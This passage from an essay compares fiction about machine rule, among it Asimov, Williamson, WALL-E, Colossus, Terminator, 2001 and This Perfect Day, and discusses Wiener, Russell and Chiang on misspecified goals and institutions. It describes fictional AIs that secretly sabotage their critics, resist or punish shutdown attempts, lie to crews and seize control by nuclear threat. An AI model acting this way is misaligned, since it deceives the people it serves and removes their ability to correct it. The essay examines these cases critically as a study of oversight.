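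She reasons from the First Law. Because a Machine serves everybody rather than one owner, the law has come to mean that it may not harm *humanity*, or let humanity come to harm. Economic upheaval would do the most harm, and the destruction of the Machines is the most likely cause of upheaval. The Machines must therefore protect themselves for humanity's sake, so they move their opponents into jobs where they can't do any damage. They do this secretly because people would be unhappy to learn that the Machines are in charge.

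Calvin assures Byerley that a Machine can't harm anybody "more than minimally", and then only to save a greater number. The second condition is easier to meet than she suggests. If losing the Machines would shorten every person's life by one year, reducing the chance of that loss by one in a million would save 3,300 years of life on average, enough to justify killing a man, let alone demoting him. The Society's members avoid worse treatment because the Machines have found a gentle way to deal with them, but the same law could justify a harsh one if a gentle way ever failed.

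Even the Machines' gentle methods include a cave-in, though nobody died as far as the official in charge of the Tropics can remember. An inquiry found that Villafranca's figures had ignored the effect of heavy rain, but he swore that the Machine had first given him a different answer, which he had followed faithfully. The official assumes he was making excuses. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was probably telling the truth, and the Machine misled him and let him take the blame.

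### An engineer who wants a dangerous job

As a boy, Underhill dreamed of building nuclear power plants. A young engineer with the same ambition might know that the work could injure her and still want to do it.

In Two Rivers, she has no chance of building the plant. The humanoids can build it themselves, so they see no reason for her to go near it. If she argues, they will politely explain that they exist to keep her safe. If she stays miserable, they will operate on her, and afterwards she will tell her friends that she can't think why she ever wanted to build it. It makes no difference how good she is or how small the danger is, because she could always be slightly safer at home.

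Asimov's ordinary robots would be nearly as bad as Williamson's. Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" appeared in the same magazine four months before Williamson's story. In it, people on a research base sometimes have to work briefly in radiation too weak to hurt them. The robots keep rushing in to drag them out, because the First Law forbids them to stand by while a human might be in danger. The managers eventually order some robots without that half of the law, which causes other trouble. Asimov therefore knew that a duty to protect people could make dangerous work impossible.

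The four Machines would let her build the plant because they look after humanity as a whole. The danger to her counts for very little in a calculation about 3.3 billion people, who need the electricity. In the Tropics, where labour is always short, the Machines might even encourage her to apply.

But if she joins the Society for Humanity, her calculations may start to come out wrong, and a less talented colleague may get the promotion she expected. She will never know whether she made the mistakes herself. Until the operation, the engineer in Two Rivers at least knows exactly what the machines have taken from her and why. Most people would still rather live under Asimov's Machines, and they would probably be right, but Villafranca's lost reputation is a more serious harm than Calvin admits.

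### The case for a kind ruler

In "Evidence", the story before "The Evitable Conflict" in *I, Robot*, Calvin argues that a robot would make the best possible official because the laws would make him incapable "of tyranny, of corruption, of stupidity, of prejudice". She suspects that Byerley is such a robot. In the later story, he protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, and she replies, "It never had any, really." People were always at the mercy of the weather, of wars and of economic forces that they didn't understand. In her view, humanity still isn't in control, but the Machines that now govern it understand these forces and can manage them.

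This is a strong argument if the comparison is with the governments people have had. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the East for the Machines, had a great-grandfather who was killed in the Japanese invasion of China and a grandfather who lived through the civil war. Neither could have done much to prevent these wars, and one vote among 3.3 billion wouldn't have given them much more influence. Under the Machines, Ching's people eat well and nobody invades them. The only leader in the story who relies on his own judgement to deal with the Society proposes banning it and requiring loyalty oaths, while the Machines damage its members' careers. Anyone who would rather do without the Machines has to state how many wars they would accept to have a say in the future.

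Googe (2017), in a university thesis on Asimov's robots, writes that Asimov still believed after the Second World War that technology could help humanity and even prevent conflict. Calvin holds an extreme form of this belief, but she isn't neutral. She likes robots "considerably better" than people, and she admits that her account of the Machines is a guess. Asimov Reviews finds in the story a "golden picture of a world dominated by the Three Laws", though it judges the story weak and largely uninteresting. That optimistic picture is mostly Calvin's. Byerley responds to her explanation with "How horrible!", and nothing that happens afterwards proves either of them right.

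Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), offer a more attractive version of machine rule. The Culture is a civilisation spread across many worlds, and vastly intelligent machines called Minds run its ships and artificial habitats. Nobody has to work, and people can take terrible risks. In *Look to Windward* (2000), some of them go rafting on lava without keeping a backup copy of their minds, so a fatal accident would be final. The Minds could easily stop them but choose not to. A drone follows a murderer to make sure he doesn't kill again, which protects other people but leaves him free to make bad choices about his own life.

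The Culture avoids the worst of what Williamson imagined, and people who dislike it can leave. When it goes to war with an alien empire, one faction objects and breaks away. But Banks's Minds are not always open with people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero, a champion game-player, agrees to a dangerous mission after a drone blackmails him, and the reader eventually learns that the drone was working for the Culture. He enjoys much of the adventure, and it helps to bring down a cruel empire. Still, he never had a fair chance to refuse, and no one above the Minds can make them behave better next time.

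### What safe people can lose

People at the mercy of droughts and depressions could learn how these worked and gradually protect themselves. Calvin's reply to Byerley treats the Machines as the same kind of master, but they watch for anyone who tries to reduce their power and make sure he fails. They also hide the explanation, so nobody can learn from the failure. Calvin is right that people never had much control over the future, but they did have some chance of gaining more, which the Machines take away.

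The Machines' secrecy would matter less if they were certain to be right about what is good for people. Calvin says that nobody else knows what humanity's ultimate good requires. She suggests it might be a farming society with fewer people, or a "completely caste-ridden" one. A man at the bottom of the new caste system might object, and he might notice a mistake that the Machines had missed. But he wouldn't know whom to tell, because the Machines wouldn't have told him that they chose the system.

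The humanoids create a similar difficulty in a different way. Asking people is ordinarily a good way to find out whether their government treats them well. But after his operation, Sledge would sincerely say that the humanoids are marvellous, and Underhill would say the same out of fear. Visitors to Two Rivers would hear only praise, and they couldn't tell from it whether the humanoids had made people happy or had merely removed everyone's ability to complain.

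The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story a Hall of Fame award in 2018 as a notable pro-freedom work, and William H. Stoddard wrote an appreciation of it for the society, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*. Readers who aren't libertarians can share the objection to the humanoids, but it needs limits. Most people accept seat belt laws, and nearly everyone thinks parents should keep small children away from fires. When Underhill drives through a stop light, the humanoid is right to stop him, because he is endangering other people as well as himself.

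A more defensible version of the objection is that adults should be able to refuse protection from risks that fall mainly on themselves, and to argue with whoever protects them from other risks. The humanoids allow neither, and operate on people who try. Asimov's Machines would let the engineer take her risks, but they punish opposition without admitting it. The Culture largely allows both, but only because the Minds continue to want it to.

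Stoddard also treats Williamson's story as part of a long exchange in which science-fiction writers comment on one another's earlier work. Asimov's laws were in print by 1942, so Williamson may well have had them in mind. It is less clear whether Asimov was replying to him in 1950. If he was, his best reply was to have the Machines plan production and leave the work to people, so that an Eastern farm worker still has work to do. Many of Underhill's troubles begin when the humanoids take over his work, long before anyone mentions surgery.

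### An order that is seven hundred years old

In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), a protective order lasts much longer than the reason for it. A company called Buy n Large has buried the Earth in rubbish and sent its customers away on starships, supposedly for five years, while robots clean up. When the clean-up fails, the head of the company concludes that the planet will never recover and sends the ships' autopilots a secret order, A113, to take control and not come back. AUTO, the autopilot of the *Axiom*, is still obeying the order seven centuries later.

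In *WALL-E*, Shelby Forthright's order that the autopilots never return to Earth was reasonable when he gave it, because people who went home would have died. His mistake was to leave the reason out of the order. If he had told the autopilots to stay away *while the Earth was poisonous*, AUTO would have had to check from time to time whether it still was. The factories in Dick's "Autofac" do have a condition for stopping, but they prevent people from meeting it. AUTO has no such condition, so when a probe brings back a living plant, AUTO tries to get rid of it.

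Meanwhile the passengers have become almost helpless. They lie in floating chairs, drink their meals through straws and talk to one another on screens, even when side by side. Their bones have shrunk, and most have probably never walked anywhere. Nobody planned this, and the robots bring them drinks only out of kindness. Portraits in the captain's cabin show each of his predecessors fatter than the last. The passengers don't complain, but they have never known anything else, so their contentment is hardly better evidence than Sledge's.

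The captain has little to do except read the morning announcements. He starts asking the ship's computer about the Earth and becomes fascinated by it, and the plant convinces him that they can go home. AUTO shows him the old message. The captain points out that it is out of date, but AUTO repeats that it must follow its directive and says they will survive aboard the *Axiom*. The captain shouts, "I don't want to survive. I want to live!"

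It is a splendid line, but the captain is speaking for thousands of passengers he hasn't consulted. One small plant doesn't prove that Earth can feed them, and they can barely stand. If asked, many might have voted to stay on the ship. The film makes his decision to return look safer than it is by having the ship's robots come along to help. Still, somebody had to decide, and the passengers didn't know there was a decision to make because AUTO had hidden it from them.

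The captain wins by struggling to his feet and switching AUTO from automatic to manual. Buy n Large had built in this manual override, and it still works after seven hundred years. Sledge deliberately built the humanoids without one because he worried about the wicked people who might use it.

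## Computers that decide who dies

Colossus, the missile computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), has no manual override, which its builders regard as its best feature. It soon takes over the world. The computers in Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970) and the *Star Trek* episode "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967) determine who must die, but they follow rules that people chose and do not seize power, and hardly anybody objects to the arrangement.

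### Handing over the missiles

Early in the film, the President of the United States tells the world that a machine called Colossus has controlled the country's nuclear weapons since three o'clock that morning. Colossus lies inside the Rocky Mountains, with its own reactor and a protective belt of radiation. It studies intelligence reports, and if it judges that an attack is coming, it chooses the weapons and fires them. The President gives two reasons for the change in his speech, which the blog Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020) transcribes at length. The first is that people make mistakes, and a mistake is now too dangerous to risk. The second is that a machine feels "no fear, no hate, no envy", so it can't start a war in a fit of temper.

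Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, adds that it maintains and defends itself and that no one can touch it. The reasons given in the speech would justify asking the computer's advice, or even giving it a veto, but they don't require putting it beyond human reach. Suppose the President and Colossus each have a one in 100 chance, in any year, of wrongly detecting an attack. If a launch needs both of them to agree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false launch falls to one in 10,000. The true figure would be higher because both would rely on the same radar, but requiring both could hardly cause more false launches than relying on either alone.

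Deterrence is a better reason to make the transfer permanent. If the President could countermand Colossus, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing him, bluffing him or cutting his telephone line. With an untouchable machine, the enemy has no such hope. But retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 from a surprise attack if America did nothing, and lose 100 if America fired back. If the chance of retaliation is *p*, the attack's expected value to the enemy is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A President who would fire back half the time would easily deter this enemy. Raising *p* to 100 per cent helps only against an enemy who hardly minds destruction, and it leaves the President no chance to correct an error.

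The online essay *Colossus*, about the film, finds it strange that the President is so complacent and that nobody doubts the wisdom of the plan. The novel is more convincing here. Jones, who by one account served as a commander in the Royal Navy throughout the Second World War, gives Forbin misgivings about handing absolute military power to a machine. The President dismisses them because he is eager to be rid of the burden. The film's President jokes about the same wish, telling his guests that Harry Truman said the buck stopped with him, and that Colossus will now take it.

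### The link with the Soviet machine

Colossus begins by announcing that there is another system, Guardian, a missile computer that the Soviet Union has built in secret. Colossus wants a communication line to it. Forbin first suspects a prank by his staff, because nobody has programmed Colossus to give orders. The President allows the connection, hoping to learn what Guardian can do. In the novel, Forbin considers the request compatible with defending the country, which is reasonable because a defence computer should have information about the other side's.

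Colossus and Guardian start with simple multiplication, go beyond human mathematics almost at once, and settle on a language that nobody else can read. Both governments fear for their secrets and cut the line between the machines. Colossus demands it back. When the President tells it to obey its superiors, Colossus launches a missile at a Siberian oil complex and Guardian launches one at an air base in Texas. The governments restore the line just in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile over Texas. The other missile destroys the oil complex and a nearby town, killing as many as 6,000 people. Moscow blames a meteorite, and Washington says a test went wrong.

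In Jones's version, the machines intercept both missiles once the governments give in, but the explosions still kill thousands. Either way, the President can't disarm Colossus or talk it out of firing, because he made sure that no enemy could. Kirkus Reviews (1967) describes the novel's outcome as "man reduced to impotency".

Colossus can fire missiles, but it needs people for everything else. When the machines threaten Moscow, Soviet agents kill Guardian's designer, Dr Kuprin. Technicians install the cameras that watch Forbin day and night, and crews re-aim the missiles at countries that Colossus doesn't yet control. Each of these people sensibly chooses to obey rather than lose a city, but each act of obedience makes the machine stronger.

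Forbin plans to have crews fit dummy triggers when they service the missiles. This would take three years, but the order to re-aim the missiles gives them an excuse to open every one sooner. He passes messages through a colleague, Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress. To see her alone, he has to persuade Colossus that he needs privacy. TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes the negotiation, in which Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex. When he says every night, Colossus replies that it asked what he requires, not what he wants, and he settles for four.

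The plot against Colossus fails. Two programmers try to overload it during routine maintenance, and it has them shot and their bodies left in view for a day. It has also known about the dummy triggers for some time. During a worldwide broadcast, it detonates warheads at missile sites in both countries to teach people not to interfere. In the novel, it also has a Soviet missile fired at Los Angeles.

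### Whether Colossus has prevented war

"The object in constructing me was to prevent war", Colossus says in the broadcast. "This object is attained." That is true if war means governments fighting each other. The American and Soviet governments have stopped threatening each other and have even worked together, though only against Colossus. But Colossus and Guardian have killed more people in nuclear explosions than both governments had since Nagasaki.

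It is also doubtful that Colossus was meant to prevent war. The President described its job as defending the United States and the free world, and a machine with that job has no obvious reason to rule America. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta gives two accounts of what went wrong, one in which Colossus follows its programming to the letter and another in which it changes its priority from national defence to controlling human behaviour. If Colossus is following its programming, its objective is misaligned and its builders should have written a better one, but if it has replaced that objective, better wording might have made no difference. The film doesn't settle which account is right, but the second fits the early scenes better, since Colossus starts giving unprogrammed orders before there is any war to prevent.

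According to Strange Horizons, an online magazine, the objective requires absolute power because people cause war, so Colossus must control them. That follows only if lesser power would not achieve the objective. Colossus could have refused to launch a first strike, shot down everyone else's missiles and left governments to argue over other disputes. In the film, it never considers this, or at least never explains why it wouldn't be enough.

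Colossus defends the killings by saying that it destroyed thousands of people to save millions later, much as Susan Calvin defends the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict". It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease, and predicts that people will come to defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". This is the cleverest part of the speech, because Colossus plans to move from threatening people to making them dependent on it. A threat has to be renewed, and somebody may eventually find a way round it. But if Colossus runs the farms and hospitals for fifty years, switching it off will kill people even if all its warheads are dummies.

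Colossus also says that rule by a machine is less humiliating than rule by other people. A Soviet citizen in 1970 had almost no say in who governed him and might have agreed, but he could expect to outlive the General Secretary. Colossus will not die of old age, and it is already clearing half a million people out of Crete to make room for a more powerful successor. It tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He answers "Never!" in the film, but the novel ends with a less certain "Never?"

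The essay *Colossus* objects that the scientists escape blame. Nobody punishes Forbin, but he blames himself for the deaths, as RetroZap's *Colossus* points out. The essay also says that Colossus destroys Guardian, but in the broadcast the two machines announce that they have become one. This affects how much hope there is, because if the machines were still rivals, people might have been able to set one against the other, as Dick's settlers do with their factories.

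### Skynet, HAL and the off switch

The first two *Terminator* films give different reasons for Skynet's attack on humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, says that the defence network came to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided on extermination in a microsecond. The common explanation that Skynet attacked because its operators tried to switch it off comes from the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In that film, the American government gives Skynet control of its strategic weapons, and its operators panic and try to shut it down when it becomes self-aware. Skynet then fires at Russia because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

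The sequel gives Skynet an understandable motive. Its operators had good reason to be frightened, and so did Skynet, but killing three billion people went far beyond self-defence. The first film gives it almost no motive, which suits a nightmare but teaches viewers little. In both films, Skynet wants nothing from people except some labour, whereas Colossus lets people live if they meet its demands. Reese was held in a camp where prisoners loaded corpses for disposal because they would otherwise have been killed. Nobody can change Skynet's decision, so the heroes have to go back to a time before it was made.

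The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* entry contrasts the emotionless Colossus with "the neurotic HAL" of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL isn't a governing system, but its reasons for killing make it a useful comparison. After it reports a fault in a part that turns out to be sound, the two astronauts who are awake, Bowman and Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the life support of three sleeping colleagues and refuses to let Bowman back in, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

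HAL kills to avoid disconnection, but that doesn't explain the false report that made the astronauts want to disconnect it. The sequel, *2010* (1984), explains the report. Officials had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, though its designers had made it to process information without distortion or concealment. HAL couldn't do both, and it broke down. Killing the crew would have resolved the conflict, since HAL could then have finished the mission without having to lie to anyone. Arthur C. Clarke had already given much the same explanation in his novel *2001*, published the same year as the first film.

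If that is right, the officials could probably have saved the crew with one radio message letting HAL tell the truth. They didn't send it because they didn't know a secret could make a computer dangerous. *Star Trek* similarly blamed a computer's maker weeks before *2001* opened. In "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), a new machine called M5 takes charge of the starship *Enterprise* and starts killing people. Its inventor had modelled its mind on his own, and he turns out to be unstable.

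In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the war computers of America, Russia and China merge into one, called AM, which kills everybody on Earth except five people. AM acts out of hatred and keeps the five alive for more than a century to torture them. It mostly uses its power over death to stop them from dying, so suicide is the only form of disobedience left. Ted, the narrator, sees a chance during a famine that AM has arranged, and the other four are dead before AM can stop it. AM then turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself.

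### Death at sixty-two

In *This Perfect Day*, the central computer, UniComp, tells people where to live, what work to do, whom to marry and whether to have children. Everybody wears a bracelet and touches it to a scanner before going anywhere or taking anything. Once a month, everybody gets a "treatment", a dose of drugs that keeps them contented and cooperative. At about 62, the treatment is a fatal overdose. People think that the old die naturally, and the computer helps maintain this belief by killing a few at 61 and others at 63.

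So nobody needs courage or a sense of duty to comply, because they just turn up for their usual monthly appointment. Anyone who became suspicious would have to confess it to an adviser at a weekly meeting, and the next dose could be stronger.

UniComp doesn't need a fixed age of death to save food, because it already decides who has children and could limit births instead. The size of a steady population equals the number of births each year multiplied by the length of a life. A million people who all die at 62 need about 16,100 births a year, while a million who all live to 80 need 12,500. UniComp could therefore give everyone another eighteen years, with no increase in population, by allowing about 22 per cent fewer births. The real objection may be that there would be more old people to look after and fewer workers to do it. One character offers a less practical explanation, that making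 lives equal in length completes the founders' idea of making everyone the same.

The hero, Chip, learned to imagine wanting things from his grandfather, who helped build the computer. Chip joins a group that has found ways to get weaker treatments, and he feels strong emotions for the first time. The authorities catch the group and drug him back into docility. Years later, an earthquake delays his treatment and he wakes up again. He kidnaps Lilac, a woman from the old group, and she fights him until her own drugs wear off. They escape to Mallorca, one of several islands missing from modern maps, and find that it is full of people like themselves. UniComp knows about the islands and lets troublemakers go there so that they won't disturb anyone else.

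Chip recruits a party to blow up the cooling system of the computer, UniComp. One of them is a spy, who marches the rest at gunpoint into a luxurious city underneath it. The inhabitants, who call themselves programmers, invite them to stay because they think anyone able enough to get that far is worth having as a ruler. Their leader is Wei Li Chun, a founder of the system, whom the public believes dead. He has kept himself alive by having his head moved to one young body after another, and he alone among the programmers may program UniComp.

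A reader who has spent most of the book blaming a computer now has to blame Wei. He chose the rule, could change it at any time, and has exempted himself and his friends. The exemption is the most damaging, because his living past 62 suggests that he doesn't really believe 62 years are enough for anyone.

Chip pretends to be loyal for nine months, then uses another group's explosives to destroy UniComp. Like the captain in *WALL-E*, he acts without asking the people affected. Before Wei dies, he admits that there is "joy in having it", meaning control, and Chip concludes that everything else Wei said was self-deception. Even if Chip is right, Wei's motives don't settle whether people were better off under his rule. The world he ran had no war, hunger or crime and very little disease. Levin ends the book with Chip flying home to Mallorca, so the reader never finds out what happens when billions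 of people miss their next treatment and can no longer use the scanners to find food.

### Casualties who walk to their deaths

"A Taste of Armageddon", which TrekCore's *A Taste of Armageddon* dates to 23 February 1967, begins with the *Enterprise* taking an ambassador, Robert Fox, to the planet Eminiar VII. The planet's leader, Anan 7, tells Captain Kirk that Eminiar VII is at war with a neighbouring planet, Vendikar, and loses millions of people a year. This puzzles Kirk's first officer, Spock, whose scans showed a prosperous planet at peace. Then an alarm goes off and a screen shows fusion bombs hitting the city, but nobody from the *Enterprise* hears anything.

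Spock works out that computers are fighting the war, which has gone on for five hundred years. They calculate Vendikar's attack and the damage it would do. The computer then lists the people whom real bombs would have killed, and those people have twenty-four hours to report to a disintegration chamber (Archive TV Musings, 2019). When the computer counts the *Enterprise* among the losses, Anan expects its crew to report as well.

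The two governments chose this arrangement by treaty because they believed real bombs would destroy both civilisations. The computers have no goals or weapons. Anan lives under the rule himself and lost his wife in an earlier attack. If either side stops killing its casualties, the other will consider the treaty broken and launch real missiles. The two governments could agree to end the killing at any time, but neither can safely do so alone.

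Kirk can hardly believe that people "just walk into a disintegration machine when they're told to". Mea 3, a young official on the latest list, explains that she wants to live as much as he does, but if she and others refuse, the real bombs will fall and far more than her own life will be lost. Given the treaty, her reasoning is good, since hiding would put a planet at risk to save one person. Guards stand at the chambers in case anyone refuses, but most people seem to go because they think it is right.

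The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* argues that these people have become extensions of the simulation, and that the computers "quite literally bring about the deaths" of their makers. The first claim describes Mea 3 well, but the second overstates the computers' role. They produce a list, which would be harmless if nobody acted on it. The essay itself says that they do only what their makers programmed them to do.

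Anan's defence of the system depends on what would happen without it. At one million deaths a year, which is less than he admits to, Eminiar has lost 500 million people in five centuries. If a real war would have killed *D* people and then ended, and the computed war kills *r* people a year, the computed war kills fewer people only if it lasts less than *D*/*r* years. At one million deaths a year, it would have passed the toll of a real war that killed 200 million people after 200 years. Anan could answer that a real war might have killed everyone, or might never have ended either. He might be right, but he can't know, and the treaty gives him no reason to find out.

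Kirk argues that the horror of war makes people stop fighting, and that Eminiar has removed the horror but kept the deaths. Star Trek Reviews agrees, and compares the computed war to war that people watch on television. His argument is plausible for this war, which spares everything except the people on the list, but it is weaker as a general rule, since many horrible wars have lasted for decades.

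Kirk destroys the computers, which ends the treaty and leaves both planets to choose between real bombs and peace talks. Fox stays behind to negotiate. The episode treats this as a triumph, but Kirk has risked two planets that aren't his, and his methods are alarming. Earlier, with his landing party held hostage, he orders the *Enterprise* to destroy the whole inhabited surface of Eminiar in two hours unless he cancels the order. Colossus makes the same kind of threat, but its first target is an oil complex.

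### Seizing power and keeping a bargain

These machines differ in whether the killing would stop if the people who made the rule changed their minds. On Eminiar it would, provided that Vendikar's rulers changed theirs too. In Levin's novel, Wei would only have to alter a program. The American President changes his mind about Colossus almost immediately but cannot stop it, and Skynet's operators also fail to stop Skynet.

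The difference affects what rebels should attack. Kirk can easily smash Eminiar's computers because nobody designed them to resist their owners, but this doesn't resolve the conflict with Vendikar, which Fox has to deal with. If he fails, the two planets can build new computers or use bombs instead. Forbin has no such conflict to settle. He concentrates on the missiles' triggers because once the missiles were harmless, he could negotiate with Colossus or ignore it.

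The two kinds overlap somewhat, because Colossus could seize only what it could reach. Two governments had each deliberately given a computer the power to destroy the other country before either machine disobeyed an order. An agreement can also become nearly as hard to change as a machine. After five hundred years, nobody who signed the treaty on Eminiar VII is still alive, and Mea 3 is preparing to die for an agreement made long before she was born.

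## Whether the stories are about machines or about institutions

At the end of *This Perfect Day*, the hero discovers that the computer he hates has been carrying out an old man's wishes, so a reader might wonder whether the book is really about a computer. Some people read stories like this as warnings about machines that follow orders too exactly, while others think the machine stands for a company, a government department or a whole economy. The interpretation affects how people should respond to the danger, because rewording an order won't help if the trouble lies with the people who gave it.

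### Wishes that come true

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made an early argument for taking the machines literally. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he complained that people dismissed Samuel Butler's fear of machine rule because they assumed a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. His counterexample was a program that learned to play draughts and, after ten to twenty hours of training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

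Wiener then turned to stories about magic, which he called "literal-minded". A sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he doesn't know the spell to stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the young man and that the company is offering the family £200.

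Wiener thought that machines could grant wishes in much the same way. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and can sell only 8,000, it has about 360,000 unsold bottles after six months. An owner who checked every Friday would never have more than 14,000. The damage therefore depends on both how bad the instruction is and how long people take to notice and intervene.

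Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, because it can't practice in real ones. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win under those rules while the country is destroyed. He concluded that when people can't interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

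This explains *WALL-E* well, since the autopilot obeys an order that omits the reason for it. It also explains Williamson's humanoids, whose directive to guard people from harm leads them to perform brain surgery on people. The film *WarGames* (1983) gives Wiener's war machine a happier ending, because its computer works through the possible games and concludes that nobody can win.

Wiener's argument is less useful for "The Machine Stops". Forster's people asked for comfort and got it for generations. If we said they should have asked for something else, any disappointment would count as a badly worded wish. The argument doesn't fit *This Perfect Day* either, because the computer does exactly what its programmer means it to do.

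Even "The Monkey's Paw" could reasonably be read as a story about a factory. Magic grants the wish through a company that runs dangerous machinery, admits no responsibility and puts a price on an employee's death.

### When everyone is looked after

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses fiction to illustrate a different danger, which he calls enfeeblement. In an interview published as *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he argues that scientific curiosity isn't natural to people. Children who somehow survived alone in the woods wouldn't write poetry or try to learn more about physics. Curiosity comes from a culture that took thousands of years to develop, so a society whose machines do everything has to work out how to raise adults who still have it.

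Russell calls "The Machine Stops" "a pretty good exploration" of this problem. In the story, the machine looks after everyone and nobody has a useful job, so people spend their time giving and listening to lectures. He jokes that Forster invented the MOOC, the free online university course, in 1909.

Enfeeblement can happen even if every instruction is perfect and carried out correctly, because people lose skills they have no reason to practise. In *WALL-E*, a better order would have brought the passengers home sooner, but it would not have undone the weakness they had already developed from sitting in their chairs.

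But Russell's account of Forster leaves out that somebody had to decide on the policies of killing strong infants and abolishing respirators. Russell calls the adults he is worried about "institutionalized", which suits Forster's characters better than he may have intended.

### The company as a runaway machine

Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer whose "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*, thinks that companies already behave like the AI that technologists fear. His BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) discusses an example from Elon Musk, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries keeps improving itself until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang suggests that technologists find this believable because they work for such companies.

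The strawberry picker lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to ask whether its current course is a good idea. The people who run companies have this ability, but he says capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes a later interview in which he said that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it.

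Russell makes a similar comparison, although he takes the danger from machines literally. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary of the lectures, he noted that people have called corporations "profit-maximising algorithms". He thought it silly to blame corporations, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules".

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts the likeness between AI and companies but rejects the conclusion Chiang draws from it. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he points out that evolution, markets and elections all pursue one result and ignore most of what people care about. People at Facebook know that friendships matter offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander grants that a future AI might well behave similarly, but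 he argues that this resemblance doesn't make such an AI impossible, just as a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star doesn't make fusion power impossible.

Some of Alexander's readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. They were only partly right, because Chiang also says that the doomsayers' fears may be sincere without reflecting a real threat, which his comparison can't establish. His psychological explanation, that internet billionaires project their own habits onto machines, also doesn't easily explain why Forster, Williamson and Wiener described such machines before Silicon Valley had internet billionaires.

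The comparison with companies fits some stories better than others. It fits *WALL-E*, in which a company fills the Earth with rubbish and then sends the order that keeps its customers away from the planet. It also fits Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005). According to one of Alexander's readers, the novel's hostile AIs are descended from trading systems and drive humanity out of the inner solar system by being too good at economics.

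The comparison with a company fits "Autofac" poorly, because Dick's factories charge nothing and deliver to people who have no money, which a company would soon stop doing. They behave more like a wartime supply ministry that has received no order to disband. Wood and Stoltz, in a post on the blog scatterplot, offer a sociological reading in which the factories stand for human institutions. This broader comparison avoids the problem of profit.

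Thomas Disch saw "Autofac" as an ecological warning. Even if the factories had handed everything over when first asked, the settlers would have run the same mines to make many of the same goods, and the tungsten could still have run out. If Disch is right, the settlers are part of the problem, since they want to save the ore largely for their own use. Another critic, Hazel Pierce, connected the story with planned obsolescence and people's buying habits. Her reading fits the unwanted Christmas decorations in the television version better than the milk and medical supplies in Dick's story.

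### Replacing the machine with people

One way to test these interpretations is to give the machine's job to people and ask whether the plot still works.

| Work | Human replacement | Would the plot still work? |
|---|---|---|
| "A Taste of Armageddon" | Umpires with dice | Yes, because the treaty does the harm |
| *This Perfect Day* | A ministry of doctors and clerks | Mostly, if they could all keep the secret |
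| *Colossus* | A group of generals | Mostly, though rivals might divide or bribe them |
| "The Machine Stops" | Repair crews who train their successors | No, because somebody would know how to mend it |
| "Autofac" | An army supply corps | Probably not, because the staff would know that the war was over |
| "With Folded Hands" | Nurses and police | No, because they would need protecting too |

The machine in "A Taste of Armageddon" is almost purely a stand-in for an institution. If two old men rolled dice to choose the dead, the episode would lose its best scenes, but its argument about the treaty would be the same. "With Folded Hands", by contrast, needs its machines, because no human organisation could watch everybody all day without putting its own staff at risk.

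"Autofac" is harder to classify. Human offices have carried on with pointless work for years, and a stubborn quartermaster might refuse to hand over his stores. But unlike the factory, he would understand O'Neill's complaint about the milk without needing a made-up word, some of his drivers would have cousins in the settlement, and he would eventually retire.

An institution is made of people, and any of them can have second thoughts. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) made this point sarcastically, doubting that in a corporation "the building, the paperwork, decides". This is a fair objection to treating a company as a machine. It also suggests that an institution with no people in it would be frightening because nobody could have second thoughts.

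### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how real institutions might end up in that condition. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because these institutions need people. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less reason to listen to them.

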